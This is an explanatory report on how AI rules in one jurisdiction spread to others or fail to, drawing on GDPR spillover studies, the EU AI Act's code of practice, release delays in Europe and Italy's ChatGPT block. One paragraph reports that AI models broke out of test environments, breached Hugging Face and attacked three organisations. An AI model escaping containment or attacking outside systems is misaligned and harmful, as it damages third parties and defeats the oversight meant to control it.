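So far the producer has sold the same model in both markets, but it could sell one version in A that meets the upstream floor of 0.6 and an older version at 0.5 in B, a practice known as version splitting. In this example it never gains by splitting, because it has already paid for the safer model and saves nothing by withholding it from B. The older version would also earn 0.1 less revenue in B, and the producer would lose 0.05 of that.

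Two changes could make version splitting profitable. First, meeting A's floor might add a running cost, such as the computing power for a second AI system to check every answer. If these checks cost the producer more than 0.05 in B, it would switch them off there. Second, the additional refusals might drive away enough customers in B that revenue there fell by 0.1 instead of rising by 0.1. The producer would then lose 0.05 by selling the safer model in B, so it would keep selling the older version there if maintaining it cost less than 0.05.

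Splitting the model into two versions weakens the link between the markets. In the extreme case, the producer would do all its safety work separately for each market and pay for it twice. It would then invest 0.25 in each, and without a rule both products would reach only 0.5. B would lose the benefit of A's upstream floor but also escape the harm from A's weak downstream floor.

Producers are more likely to vary filters between countries than to vary training data or the protection of the model's weights. Better training data and weight protection are mostly one-time costs, and they rarely annoy customers. Filters add a cost to every answer and are easy to switch off by country. A rule that producers can satisfy with filters may therefore do little for people abroad, even if it makes the product at home just as safe as a rule about training would.

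### What earlier two-country models found

Economists studied unequal standards long before AI, usually in models with two firms that make finished products of different quality. *Asymmetric International Minimum Quality Standards and Vertical Differentiation* (Boom, 1995) compares a case in which two countries have the same minimum standard with one in which their standards differ. As long as neither firm has to leave the stricter country, unequal standards lead both firms to sell better products in both countries, prices are lower, consumers gain and both firms earn less.

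*International Trade, Minimum Quality Standards and the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Petropoulou, 2008) describes Boom's model, in which firms can't tailor quality to each country. A firm that improves its product to stay in the stricter country therefore sells the better product in the other country too. If the two standards are too far apart, a firm may leave the stricter market. Boom's result resembles the upstream floor in the two-market example, where A's rule helps B until the producer leaves.

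Lutz's *International Coordination of Quality Standards and Vertical Product Differentiation* adds governments that choose their own standards. One region is larger and richer, and its firm can develop quality more cheaply. When each region applies its standard to everything on sale there, the richer region's standard determines the quality of the weaker firm's product in both regions, and the poorer region's standard has no direct effect. The weaker firm stays in the richer region only if selling a better product in both regions earns at least as much as selling a worse one at home. The AI producer makes the same comparison when it decides whether to leave A.

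Lutz finds that the richer region's government raises its standard to that limit. If its own firm has a large enough cost advantage, the government goes further and sets a standard that keeps the foreign firm out. Its consumers lose some choice, but the government gives more weight to the better quality of the remaining product. In the AI example, A has no such reason to drive out the producer, because it has no other supplier, but a country with a strong producer of its own might.

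In Petropoulou's model, better quality makes every unit more expensive to make, as better cloth does for a shirt. Boom's firms instead pay for quality in advance, as a drug company pays for research. Because Petropoulou's firms save money on every unit of lower quality, they can tailor their products to each country. One country's standard then affects the profits of the other country's firm, but not the quality of products sold in the other country.

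Those profits are enough to distort both governments' choices. Petropoulou's governments count their own consumers and their own firm, and ignore the foreign firm's losses. The results depend on who makes the better product:

| What each country imports | Standards the governments choose | Compared with the best common standard |
|---|---|---|
| Both import the better product | 0.347 in both | Too strict |
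| Both import the worse product | 0.240 in both | Slightly too lax |
| One imports the better product, the other the worse | 0.347 and 0.240 | One too strict, one slightly too lax |

The best common standard is 0.252 in the units of Petropoulou's model. When both countries import the better product, each sets a strict standard that hurts the foreign firm and helps its own. By Petropoulou's figures, this leaves each country about 2% worse off than having no standards. When only one country imports the better product, that country would lose about 4% by moving to the best common standard, while the other would gain about 9%. The first country therefore has no reason to agree unless the second compensates it.

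For AI, this would mean that places that import the most advanced models set stricter rules than places that make them. The EU's rules are stricter than those of the American states, which is consistent with this, but Europeans may simply care more about these risks. Petropoulou's model leaves out harm to anyone but the buyer, so a standard that is too strict in her sense may still be too lax for a model that could help someone attack a hospital.

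A standard can also affect other countries by changing which firms survive. *International Spillovers of Quality Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) models a standard as a fixed cost that every seller in a country must pay, and assumes that each firm's quality is fixed. Low-quality firms stop selling there. The remaining firms become more profitable, which attracts new high-quality firms, and these also sell abroad. Wages in the regulating country fall relative to wages elsewhere, so foreigners can buy its products more cheaply.

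Macedoni and Weinberger fit this model to trade data and estimate what a country gains if every other country sets the standard that is best for itself. The gain is just over a quarter of what the country would get from setting its own best standard. Without the entry of new firms, this spillover would be four-fifths smaller. It disappears under the most common assumption about demand in trade models, in which every firm adds the same percentage to its costs when setting prices. The estimates measure gains from shifting production towards better firms, which may be small in an industry with only a few leading producers. They leave out the direct benefits of safer products.

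None of these four models separates the firm that builds a technology from the firm that adapts it, so none has an equivalent of A's weak downstream floor, which makes B less safe without any firm leaving a market. In Boom's and Lutz's models, a firm that sells in the stricter country has to meet the standard itself. In the AI example, the producer can leave that work to a deployer that serves only A.

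### Which results depend on the numbers

The exact thresholds come from the parameters chosen for this example and don't apply outside it, but the directions of the effects depend less on those parameters. As with a single market, the producer benefits from doing slightly less work once A's deployer has to make up part of the difference. B's deployer has no such duty, so B's product gets worse. This reasoning doesn't require equal markets or an equal revenue split. Laufer and colleagues also expect their proof of backfiring in the one-market game to extend to costs that rise more steeply than the square of safety.

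The size of the effects depends on how large the two markets are. The table below varies only the revenue that a unit of safety earns in B.

| Revenue from safety in B | Downstream floors in A that backfire there | Safety in B with no rule | Safety in B under such a floor | Highest upstream floor before the producer leaves A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of A's | 0.44–0.56 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
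| Equal to A's | 0.625–0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| Four times A's | 1.375–1.5 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.08 |

The safety of B's product falls by 0.25 in every row, which is a two-thirds drop when B is small but only a one-ninth drop when B is large. A large country's weak rule can therefore do serious harm in a small country that had no part in making it. Large countries can also demand more safety before the producer leaves. A can require a model 2.5 times as safe as the unregulated one when it is four times as large as B, but only about 1.7 times as safe when it is a quarter of B's size.

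The harm is smaller when the producer gets a smaller share of revenue. If the markets are equal and the producer gets 10% of revenue instead of half, only floors from 0.525 to 0.55 backfire in A, and B's safety falls from 0.55 to 0.5.

The results also depend on customers in B paying for safety. If they don't, the producer invests in safety only for A, and B's product has a safety of 0.25, all from the shared model. A downstream floor of 0.49 in A would then cut B's safety to zero. An upstream floor in A would still help B, but if the safer model cost even slightly more to run in B, the producer would have an incentive to sell a separate version there. Customers probably won't pay for safeguards against misuse, which protect strangers more than they protect the customer.

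The results also depend on the form of the deployers' costs. If safety data has a constant price, as in Tsoy's model, a downstream safety floor in A would not change B's products, and a moderate upstream floor in A would save B's deployers money without making their chatbots safer.

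## When does a strict standard spread beyond its own jurisdiction?

A strict standard spreads when firms would rather sell one compliant product everywhere than keep a laxer version for other markets. After the EU's 2018 privacy law, most American websites that strengthened their privacy terms reserved the best protections for Europeans, although many scholars had expected firms to apply the law's standard everywhere. In AI, confining a duty to one market is expensive if it changes the model itself, but not if it only affects notices, filters or product features.

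### From car exhausts to the Brussels effect

California has often set stricter emission limits for cars than the US government or other states. The political scientist David Vogel made the case famous in *Trading Up* (1995), and the spread of strict rules through trade became known as the "California effect". According to Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects*, Vogel argued that firms that already had to meet a strict standard in one place lobbied for similar laws in others. Many later writers instead took the effect to mean that carmakers built every car to California's standard because making two versions of each model would cost more.

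In a 2012 article and a 2020 book, the legal scholar Anu Bradford applied the idea to the EU and called it the Brussels effect. In its de facto form, companies follow EU rules in countries that don't require them to. In its de jure form, other governments copy the rules. The de facto form can lead to the de jure form, because a company that already complies everywhere loses little if its own government adopts the same law, and its local rivals then have to comply too.

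Bradford names five conditions for the de facto form, and *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) sets them out in relation to AI.

| Condition | What it means for a firm | What the firm does if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Leaving the EU would cost more than complying | Leaves the EU |
| Regulatory capacity | The EU can write workable rules and enforce them | Ignores the rule |
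| Stringency | A product that meets EU rules is legal almost everywhere | Follows a stricter country's rule, or several rules at once |
| Inelastic targets | The rule doesn't drive away demand or push business out of the EU's reach | Moves its sales elsewhere |
| Non-divisibility | Separate versions are impossible or too expensive | Sells two versions |

The first four conditions determine whether a firm makes a compliant product and whether it could sell that product elsewhere, while the fifth determines whether people elsewhere get it.

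Cars show how the fifth condition can change. For years carmakers sold some models in a California version and a "49-state" version for the rest of the country. Suppose cleaner equipment adds $150 to the cost of a car, and keeping a second version without it costs $60 million a year. The second version is worth keeping only if the carmaker sells more than 400,000 of them a year. If other states adopt California's limits, as federal law allows, and the remaining market shrinks to 300,000 cars a year, the second version saves only $45 million on equipment. The carmaker then builds every car to California's standard, including those for states that never adopted it.

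These figures are invented, but the comparison behind them is general. A firm splits its product if

n × s > F

where n is the number of customers in the laxer market, s is what the firm gains per customer by selling them the laxer version, and F is the yearly cost of keeping two versions. For a car, F is low if workers can simply leave a part off, and high if the laxer version needs its own engine and its own tests.

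Firms may also apply a strict standard everywhere because customers like it or because it improves their reputation. Frankenreiter argues that the reason affects whether customers in the laxer market benefit. If they value the protection, both they and the firm gain. If the firm extends it only to avoid the cost of a second version, those customers may pay for something they didn't want. This argument is weaker for safety rules that also protect bystanders, who have no say in either case.

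### Did Americans get European privacy rights?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, such as the right to have it erased, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It doesn't apply when an American company deals with a customer in America, but Google and Facebook changed their privacy policies for users everywhere. Supporters of the Brussels effect often cite these changes.

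To find out whether other companies did the same, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were leading sites in the United States run by companies outside the EU. In the two weeks around the start of the GDPR, these sites added text amounting to almost 20% of their policies on average. But only 18% of them rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook did.

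Much of the new text didn't apply to Americans. Frankenreiter had 150 of the US policies checked by hand against nine GDPR requirements. In October 2018 the average policy met 2.98 of them for European customers and 1.23 for Americans. Only ten of the 150 policies met more than half the requirements for Americans, while 52 did for Europeans.

Companies found several ways to treat European users differently from everyone else. Amazon changed the policies on its European sites but not on its American one. WhatsApp did much the same, although Facebook owned it. Pinterest showed everyone a new policy but reserved certain rights for users in Europe. Airbnb at first let any user ask it to erase their data, then in January 2019 limited full deletion to "certain jurisdictions".

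Frankenreiter also tested whether cost explained why some sites gave everyone the same rights, and found that larger sites were more likely to do so. If cost were the reason, small sites should have been more likely to, because they have fewer customers over whom to spread the fixed cost of a second policy. In the statistical model, a typical site with 22 million monthly visits had a 24% chance of adopting one stronger policy for all, compared with 40% for a site with 113 million visits and 81% for a dating or adult site with 22 million. This suggests that companies extended the rights where customers worried most about privacy, or where a famous company wanted to keep regulators away. The test covers only 70 sites, so the percentages are rough.

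A second study seems to contradict this. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, compared the American and European privacy policies of 177 firms and found that 75% used the same policy in both places. They conclude that the cost of following different standards within one firm drives the spread. In an interview for NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, they add that the best predictor was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU, perhaps because its European lawyers persuaded their American colleagues to take the law seriously.

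Pinterest's American and European users read the same policy, but it set different terms for each group. The 75% figure therefore doesn't show that Americans received European rights in three-quarters of cases. The two studies also sampled different companies. Both found that a good deal of European wording reached American policies, and their findings differ mainly on how much protection came with it.

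### What websites outside the EU did

A company may change its practices without changing its privacy policy, so Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, measured what websites did. They followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted how often each one contacted outside companies, for instance to load an advertisement or measure traffic. Such contacts can pass on a visitor's data. Contacts that place a cookie, a small file used to recognise the visitor later, are the clearest sign of tracking.

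| Website based in | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside contacts | Change in contacts with cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Websites in the last row reduced their outside contacts although the law didn't require it, which Peukert and colleagues interpret as a sign of a Brussels effect. The effect was small and brief. These sites contacted about 15 outside companies each, so a fall of 2.2% means roughly one contact fewer for every three websites. Contacts with cookies had returned to their earlier level by October 2018, and by November the number of contacts was well above its level before the law. The fall in cookies lasted in the three groups that the law covered.

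Even this small effect may not come from the cost of running two versions. In 2018 many companies outside the EU didn't know whether the GDPR applied to them, so some may have cut their contacts as a precaution. Peukert and colleagues also had no comparison group of websites that the law couldn't have affected, and they warn against strong causal claims.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. A company can limit a legal right to Europeans with one sentence in its privacy policy, but removing an advertising service from its website's code affects every visitor unless the company builds a way to tell them apart. Frankenreiter also makes this point and accepts that a study of privacy policies would miss changes to the code.

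Since then, websites have become good at telling visitors apart. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited the same 525 globally popular sites from ten countries and found that visits from Germany and Spain led to 50.5% fewer connections to trackers than visits from the other eight. Only 28% of the sites showed cookie banners in all ten countries. A similar share showed none anywhere, and most of the rest showed them only in Germany and Spain, according to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*. Yu and colleagues call this a "Brussels shield" because the law protects Europeans but does not do much for anyone else. Many sites now buy ready-made consent software, which has probably made it cheaper to treat visitors differently. A standard that spreads because firms find it difficult to treat jurisdictions differently may therefore stop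 applying abroad once they can buy software that does this.

### The first predictions for AI

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) was the first full attempt to apply Bradford's conditions to AI. It dates from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, when the AI Act was still a proposal with no special duties for general-purpose models.

"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" predicted that companies would choose to apply some of the EU's AI Act outside the EU, mainly where they would otherwise have to practise "early forking". This means changing a basic feature at the start of development and then maintaining two sets of software.

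| Part of the proposed Act | Expected to spread through firms' conduct? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, some systems for managing workers, some legal technology | Yes, particularly likely | Multinational firms; separate versions expensive |
| Duties on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | May be particularly likely | These affect how a firm develops the whole product |
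| Credit scoring and many government uses | Less likely | Markets are already regional |
| Telling people that they face an AI system or AI-made content | Modest chance | Removing the label elsewhere could look dishonest |
| Bans on certain uses | Small chance | A ban on subliminal techniques might change recommendation systems; other bans might shape norms |
| General-purpose models | Possible | Producers may want every product built on their model to meet EU rules |

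By this reasoning, the Berlin company from the earlier example would sell New Yorkers the same medical chatbot it sells in Germany. Nobody can check that prediction until the Act's high-risk duties for such products apply.

Experience with cookie banners casts doubt on the prediction about labels. Websites hide the banners from most of the world, and few seem to suffer for it. Labels on AI-made videos may be different, because a viewer who learns that a company labels such videos only in Europe could feel deceived. Any pressure to label them everywhere would then come from concern for reputation, since the label itself is easy to remove.

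The prediction about general-purpose models now matters most, because the final Act does regulate their producers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute about whether it will come true. Christoph (2026) argues that a producer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and other customers the legal minimum. This is cheap because the model, the expensive part, already exists. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for these models apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would cost so much that producers who sign the code will follow it worldwide.

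Each is right about a different kind of duty, and Christoph accepts that rules for the most advanced models may eventually require changes to the models themselves. If Christoph is right about paperwork, a hospital software company in New York could receive the same well-tested model as its German rival but none of the documents explaining where the model fails, which it needs to build on the model safely.

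So far there is little sign that the Act has spread through documents. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that providers of language models still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies around the world. Only the French company Mistral referred to the AI Act, in a supplementary document. However, most of the Act's duties would not appear in privacy policies, so this is weak evidence about safety.

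### Which countries have copied the AI Act?

Siegmann and Anderljung also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, especially those of countries that trade heavily with the EU. An early count found few copies. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy, named Peru as the clearest follower, with two AI laws that resemble the EU's. Canada and Brazil had similar drafts that were stuck in their legislatures. Norway was adopting the Act itself. Britain and Switzerland, which trade heavily with the EU, chose lighter approaches, as did Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand.

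Some laws that appear to copy the EU's rules kept their vocabulary but dropped their main requirements. South Korea's law uses the language of risk and transparency but requires no outside audit before a product goes on sale. Almada listed Colorado's 2024 act among the laws that commentators traced to the EU, but Colorado has since replaced it.

The survey by Schwab and colleagues is more recent and looks at individual provisions instead of whole laws. It covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no leading AI producer of their own, as of July 2026. Sixteen of the twenty address at least three of four subjects (assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents), but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires producers to evaluate their models. The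 binding duties that exist mostly fall on deployers, online platforms and firms that a regulator already supervised for other reasons. In Laufer and colleagues' game, regulating finished products without regulating the underlying model can backfire.

The Act has inspired fewer copies than the GDPR, which Almada attributes to friction and resistance. Friction includes a shortage of technical and legal experts in countries that might otherwise copy the Act. Resistance comes from companies that lobby against it and from governments that want their own approach. Almada and Anca Radu question whether the Act meets Bradford's condition of stringency. The EU has limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights, so another country could protect those rights more strictly, and a product that met EU rules might then be illegal there. They also warn that a country that copied the Act would be relying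 on a product-safety law, which is poorly suited to protecting rights.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the EU should expect to set a world standard. The GDPR dealt with a familiar problem, whereas nobody yet knows which AI risks will prove most serious or which rules will work. Crum expects "experimentalist governance", in which each government tries its own rules, watches the results elsewhere and borrows what works. The EU's AI Act suits this approach because many of its provisions set procedures and leave the details open.

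South Korea's selective borrowing fits Crum's account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which governments avoid expensive rules because they want AI investment. Better evidence would be the EU changing its own rules because a foreign rule had worked well. New York clearly borrowed from California when it replaced its own test for frontier models with California's, but both are states in one country.

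Copying a law also achieves little without enforcement. Brazil's privacy law closely follows the GDPR, yet Help Net Security reports that tracking there is much closer to levels in countries with weaker consent rules than to those in Germany and Spain. Brazil's regulator has so far focused on data breaches. Counting AI laws modelled on the EU's would likewise overstate their effect.

### Which AI duties are hard to confine?

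The privacy evidence suggests asking of each AI duty what a producer would have to do to limit it to Europe.

| Duty | How a producer could confine it to the EU | Likely to reach other markets? |
|---|---|---|
| Safer training | Train or fine-tune a second model and maintain both | Yes |
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | Sell a different model elsewhere, since the results apply to every copy | Yes, if the producer fixes faults in the model itself |
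| Protecting the weights from theft | Keep a less secure copy elsewhere, which thieves could target | Yes |
| Documents for deployers | Send them only to customers who sell in the EU | Only if other customers insist |
| Filters on questions and answers | Switch them off by country | Only if they are cheap and customers don't mind them |
| Notices and labels | Show them by location | Rarely, unless hiding them looks dishonest |
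| Product features, such as a right to human review | Offer them by location | Rarely |

A rule that specifies only a result lets the producer choose the method. Suppose the EU requires a model to refuse certain questions about weapons. The producer could retrain the model once for $30 million, or add a filter that costs a tenth of a cent per answer. With five billion answers a year in Europe, the filter would cost $5 million a year there. If the producer replaces its models every year or two, it will choose the filter and use it only in Europe, because filtering the ten billion answers it gives elsewhere would add $10 million a year.

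Training duties may also become easier to confine to one jurisdiction. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch, so a producer could build one cautious model and fine-tune a less restricted version for other markets. It would still have to test, update and support both versions, and a leak of the less restricted one could harm Europeans too. For now, these drawbacks make a single model more attractive. But within a few years, consent software made it cheaper to run different versions of a website for different regions, and similar tools could do the same for AI models.

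## How have AI companies acted under differing rules?

When one jurisdiction has stricter rules than others, AI companies have usually kept the same model and changed things like the data they collect, the features they switch on or the launch date. A few have left a market, and many have pressed governments to change the rules. Privacy law accounts for most of the documented delays in Europe. There is no strong evidence that the AI Act has kept a model out of the EU, but the Commission has only been able to enforce the Act's duties for producers since August 2026.

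### Who signed the EU's code of practice?

On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Producers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table is based on the signatory list in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

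| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed in full (21) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow, WRITER, Cohere, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Bria AI, AI Studio Delta, Dweve, Open Hippo |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, among others |

A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act and, according to the European Commission, show by other means that it does. Signing mainly makes it easier to deal with the regulator. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company can therefore have good reason to sign even if it plans to change nothing outside Europe. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's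 *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI accepted that part of the code promotes safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

Meta has been reluctant in the United States as well as in Europe. In June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models to a voluntary review that OpenAI and Google had already joined, according to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

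Meta might also reduce its European duties by publishing a model's weights. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company released Muse Wonder in October 2026 without saying whether it would publish the weights. But Meta describes Muse Wonder as a match for ChatGPT and Claude, so the model is probably above the threshold at which the Act's exemption for open models ends. In that case, publishing the weights would save Meta little paperwork.

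### One safety framework or several?

Both the EU's code and California's SB 53 call for a safety framework, a document that explains how a producer tests its models and what it does about the dangers it finds. California requires large producers to publish theirs. Signatories to the code give the full version to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only if this helps assess or reduce the risks.

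An AI company can write one document to cover differing rules or keep several. In December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. In July 2026, OpenAI explained how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the EU's code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

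Companies' commitments differ somewhat by place. The EU's code includes harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, while California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves it out. A company that tests for manipulation to satisfy the EU also learns about the model it sells in California, but California's law doesn't oblige it to act on the result. The larger difference may be whether the public can read about a company's tests and safeguards.

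### What checks of producers' conduct have found

The AI Act requires producers to publish a summary of the data they used to train each model. This duty is a useful test of conduct because anyone can check whether the summary exists. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the AI accountability research group AIAL, gives the results of such a check in August 2026. The researchers found the summaries by Google, Anthropic and Mistral only after a long manual search, on pages they came across almost by accident. OpenAI had put its summary in a general help page about the AI Act. All four companies had signed the code in full.

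Tech Policy Press argues that large developers are skirting the EU duty to publish a summary of their training data, although these summaries could give copyright holders, privacy regulators and researchers their best view yet of that data. People everywhere, including deployers outside the EU, can benefit from a published summary, but only if they can find it.

The Commission is now looking at more serious conduct. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information, including whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU.

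Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The dispute matters outside Europe because companies test a model before selling it anywhere. A European rule could make those tests safer for every market if the Commission's powers cover them; otherwise, the EU can regulate models on sale but not the dangers of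 developing them.

### Does citing the AI Act mean following it?

Much less is known about companies that use AI or build it into their products. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity, analysed 2,973 companies in July 2026 and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU. The Foundation calls this evidence of a visible but "not yet broad-based" Brussels effect.

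That percentage is based on a small number of companies. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that only 13% of the companies in the sample have a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those refer to the Act. That is about 205 companies, of which about 96, or 3% of the whole sample, are based outside the EU. Roughly 34 of those 96 (35%) are American, more than from any other non-EU country.

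The Act also applies to foreign companies, even if only the results of their AI systems are used in the EU. An American insurer with a Paris office could cite the Act because it has to comply in Paris, but leave the software that handles its Ohio claims unchanged. Many companies did much the same with their privacy policies after 2018.

The Foundation's data come from public disclosures and a company survey, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. Companies decide what to disclose, and those with large legal departments probably disclose more. This may explain why foreign companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight and openness about data. The Act may also have improved their practices, or they may have been better organised to begin with. Researchers would need records of what the companies did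 before the Act, and a comparison with similar companies that have no European business, to tell these explanations apart.

Checks on AI are rarer than policies about it. Only 12.4% of the companies require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it. Thomson Reuters reports from the same data project that 72% of companies carry out no AI impact assessments. More than 230 companies have signed the voluntary pledges in the EU's AI Pact, according to data.europa.eu, but a pledge to map AI systems or improve oversight does not show that a company has done so.

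### Local versions

In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies for the EU, took X to court over the training of its chatbot Grok. X agreed to permanently stop training Grok on EU users' public posts, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. The agreement doesn't protect Americans' posts, even if they use the same chatbot as Europeans. X could comply without building a second model by leaving the EU posts out of the training data.

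Apple switched its chargers to USB-C worldwide after the EU required this, which Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give as a recent example of the Brussels effect. But in response to EU rules, it also varies its new assistant, Siri AI, by location and even by device. A separate phone for Europe would need its own parts and production, whereas Apple can switch a software feature on or off by country.

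*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, describes a similar split among American companies that opposed the EU's earlier rules for online platforms. Some went to court, while others redesigned only the services they offered in Europe. The article expects the AI Act to have more influence outside the EU than those rules did, because running separate systems of AI governance may be too complicated and legally risky. That could be true of a company's internal procedures even if its products still differ from country to country.

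### Which laws delay AI releases in Europe?

The most systematic evidence on delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the AI policy research centre GovAI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the United States, or never, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

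GovAI found 68 delayed or withheld releases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately. It tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main legal obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Features that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text features.

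Several well-known cases fit this pattern:

- Google brought its chatbot Bard to the EU in July 2023 after a delay over privacy. Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023) reports that the Irish regulator credited the company with changes before the launch, including more transparency and new controls for users.
- In June 2024 Meta postponed upgrades to its Llama products in Europe after the same regulator objected to training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, according to Taylor Wessing (2024).

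In Google's case the delay did more than keep a product away, because Europeans got a better version when it arrived.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed or blocked any release. But the Act's duties for producers applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any public release in the EU or the UK.

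The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection rules, so comparing them helps separate the effect of a law's text from the effect of its enforcement. GovAI thinks the EU's higher rate probably reflects tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. The gap is more striking because the UK is the smaller market, which should give companies less reason to adapt a product for it. However, an English-only product is ready for the UK but not for most of the EU.

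A delay can also affect deployers and consumers differently. Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, but developers in the EU and the United States got access on the same day. The Berlin company could have started building its chatbot on the model before its patients could use Anthropic's own chatbot.

### Siri AI and competition law

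Apple announced in June 2026 that Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. By Apple's account, regulators would require it to give any rival assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple offered to build an intermediary that would give rivals safer access, and to introduce it over 18 months while Siri AI was already available, but the European Commission refused.

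A Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the Digital Markets Act prevents Apple from launching new products and that the decision was Apple's alone, according to Newsday (2026). Both accounts can be accurate, because the law doesn't forbid Siri AI but sets a condition for launching it that Apple doesn't want to meet.

Apple still planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on Mac computers and its Vision Pro headset. The AI Act and the privacy rules apply on those devices too, so they are unlikely to be the reason the assistant is missing from the iPhone. This makes Siri AI an unusually clear case of a delay linked to competition law, though it is still unclear whether Apple is protecting its users or its market position.

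Other explanations are possible. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) suggests that the product isn't finished, since many languages are still missing, but missing languages would be a problem on a Mac as well. Apple has also delayed Siri AI in China (Chen, 2026, *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*), where EU competition law doesn't apply. Siri AI was still unavailable on European iPhones on 2 November 2026.

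### Leaving a market

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, accusing it of collecting personal data unlawfully and failing to check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, with an age check for new Italian users and a form that let people in the EU object to the use of their data for training.

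For most of the cases above, nobody knows what the company would have done without the rule. The Italian block is a better test of what losing access does, because it came suddenly and neighbouring countries kept ChatGPT. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks rose, which may partly explain the recovery.

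The same economists later studied more than 36,000 GitHub users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). During the block, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. The first figure is therefore a poor guide to what a country loses when a chatbot becomes unavailable. Neither paper measures whether the block achieved its purpose of making people's data safer.

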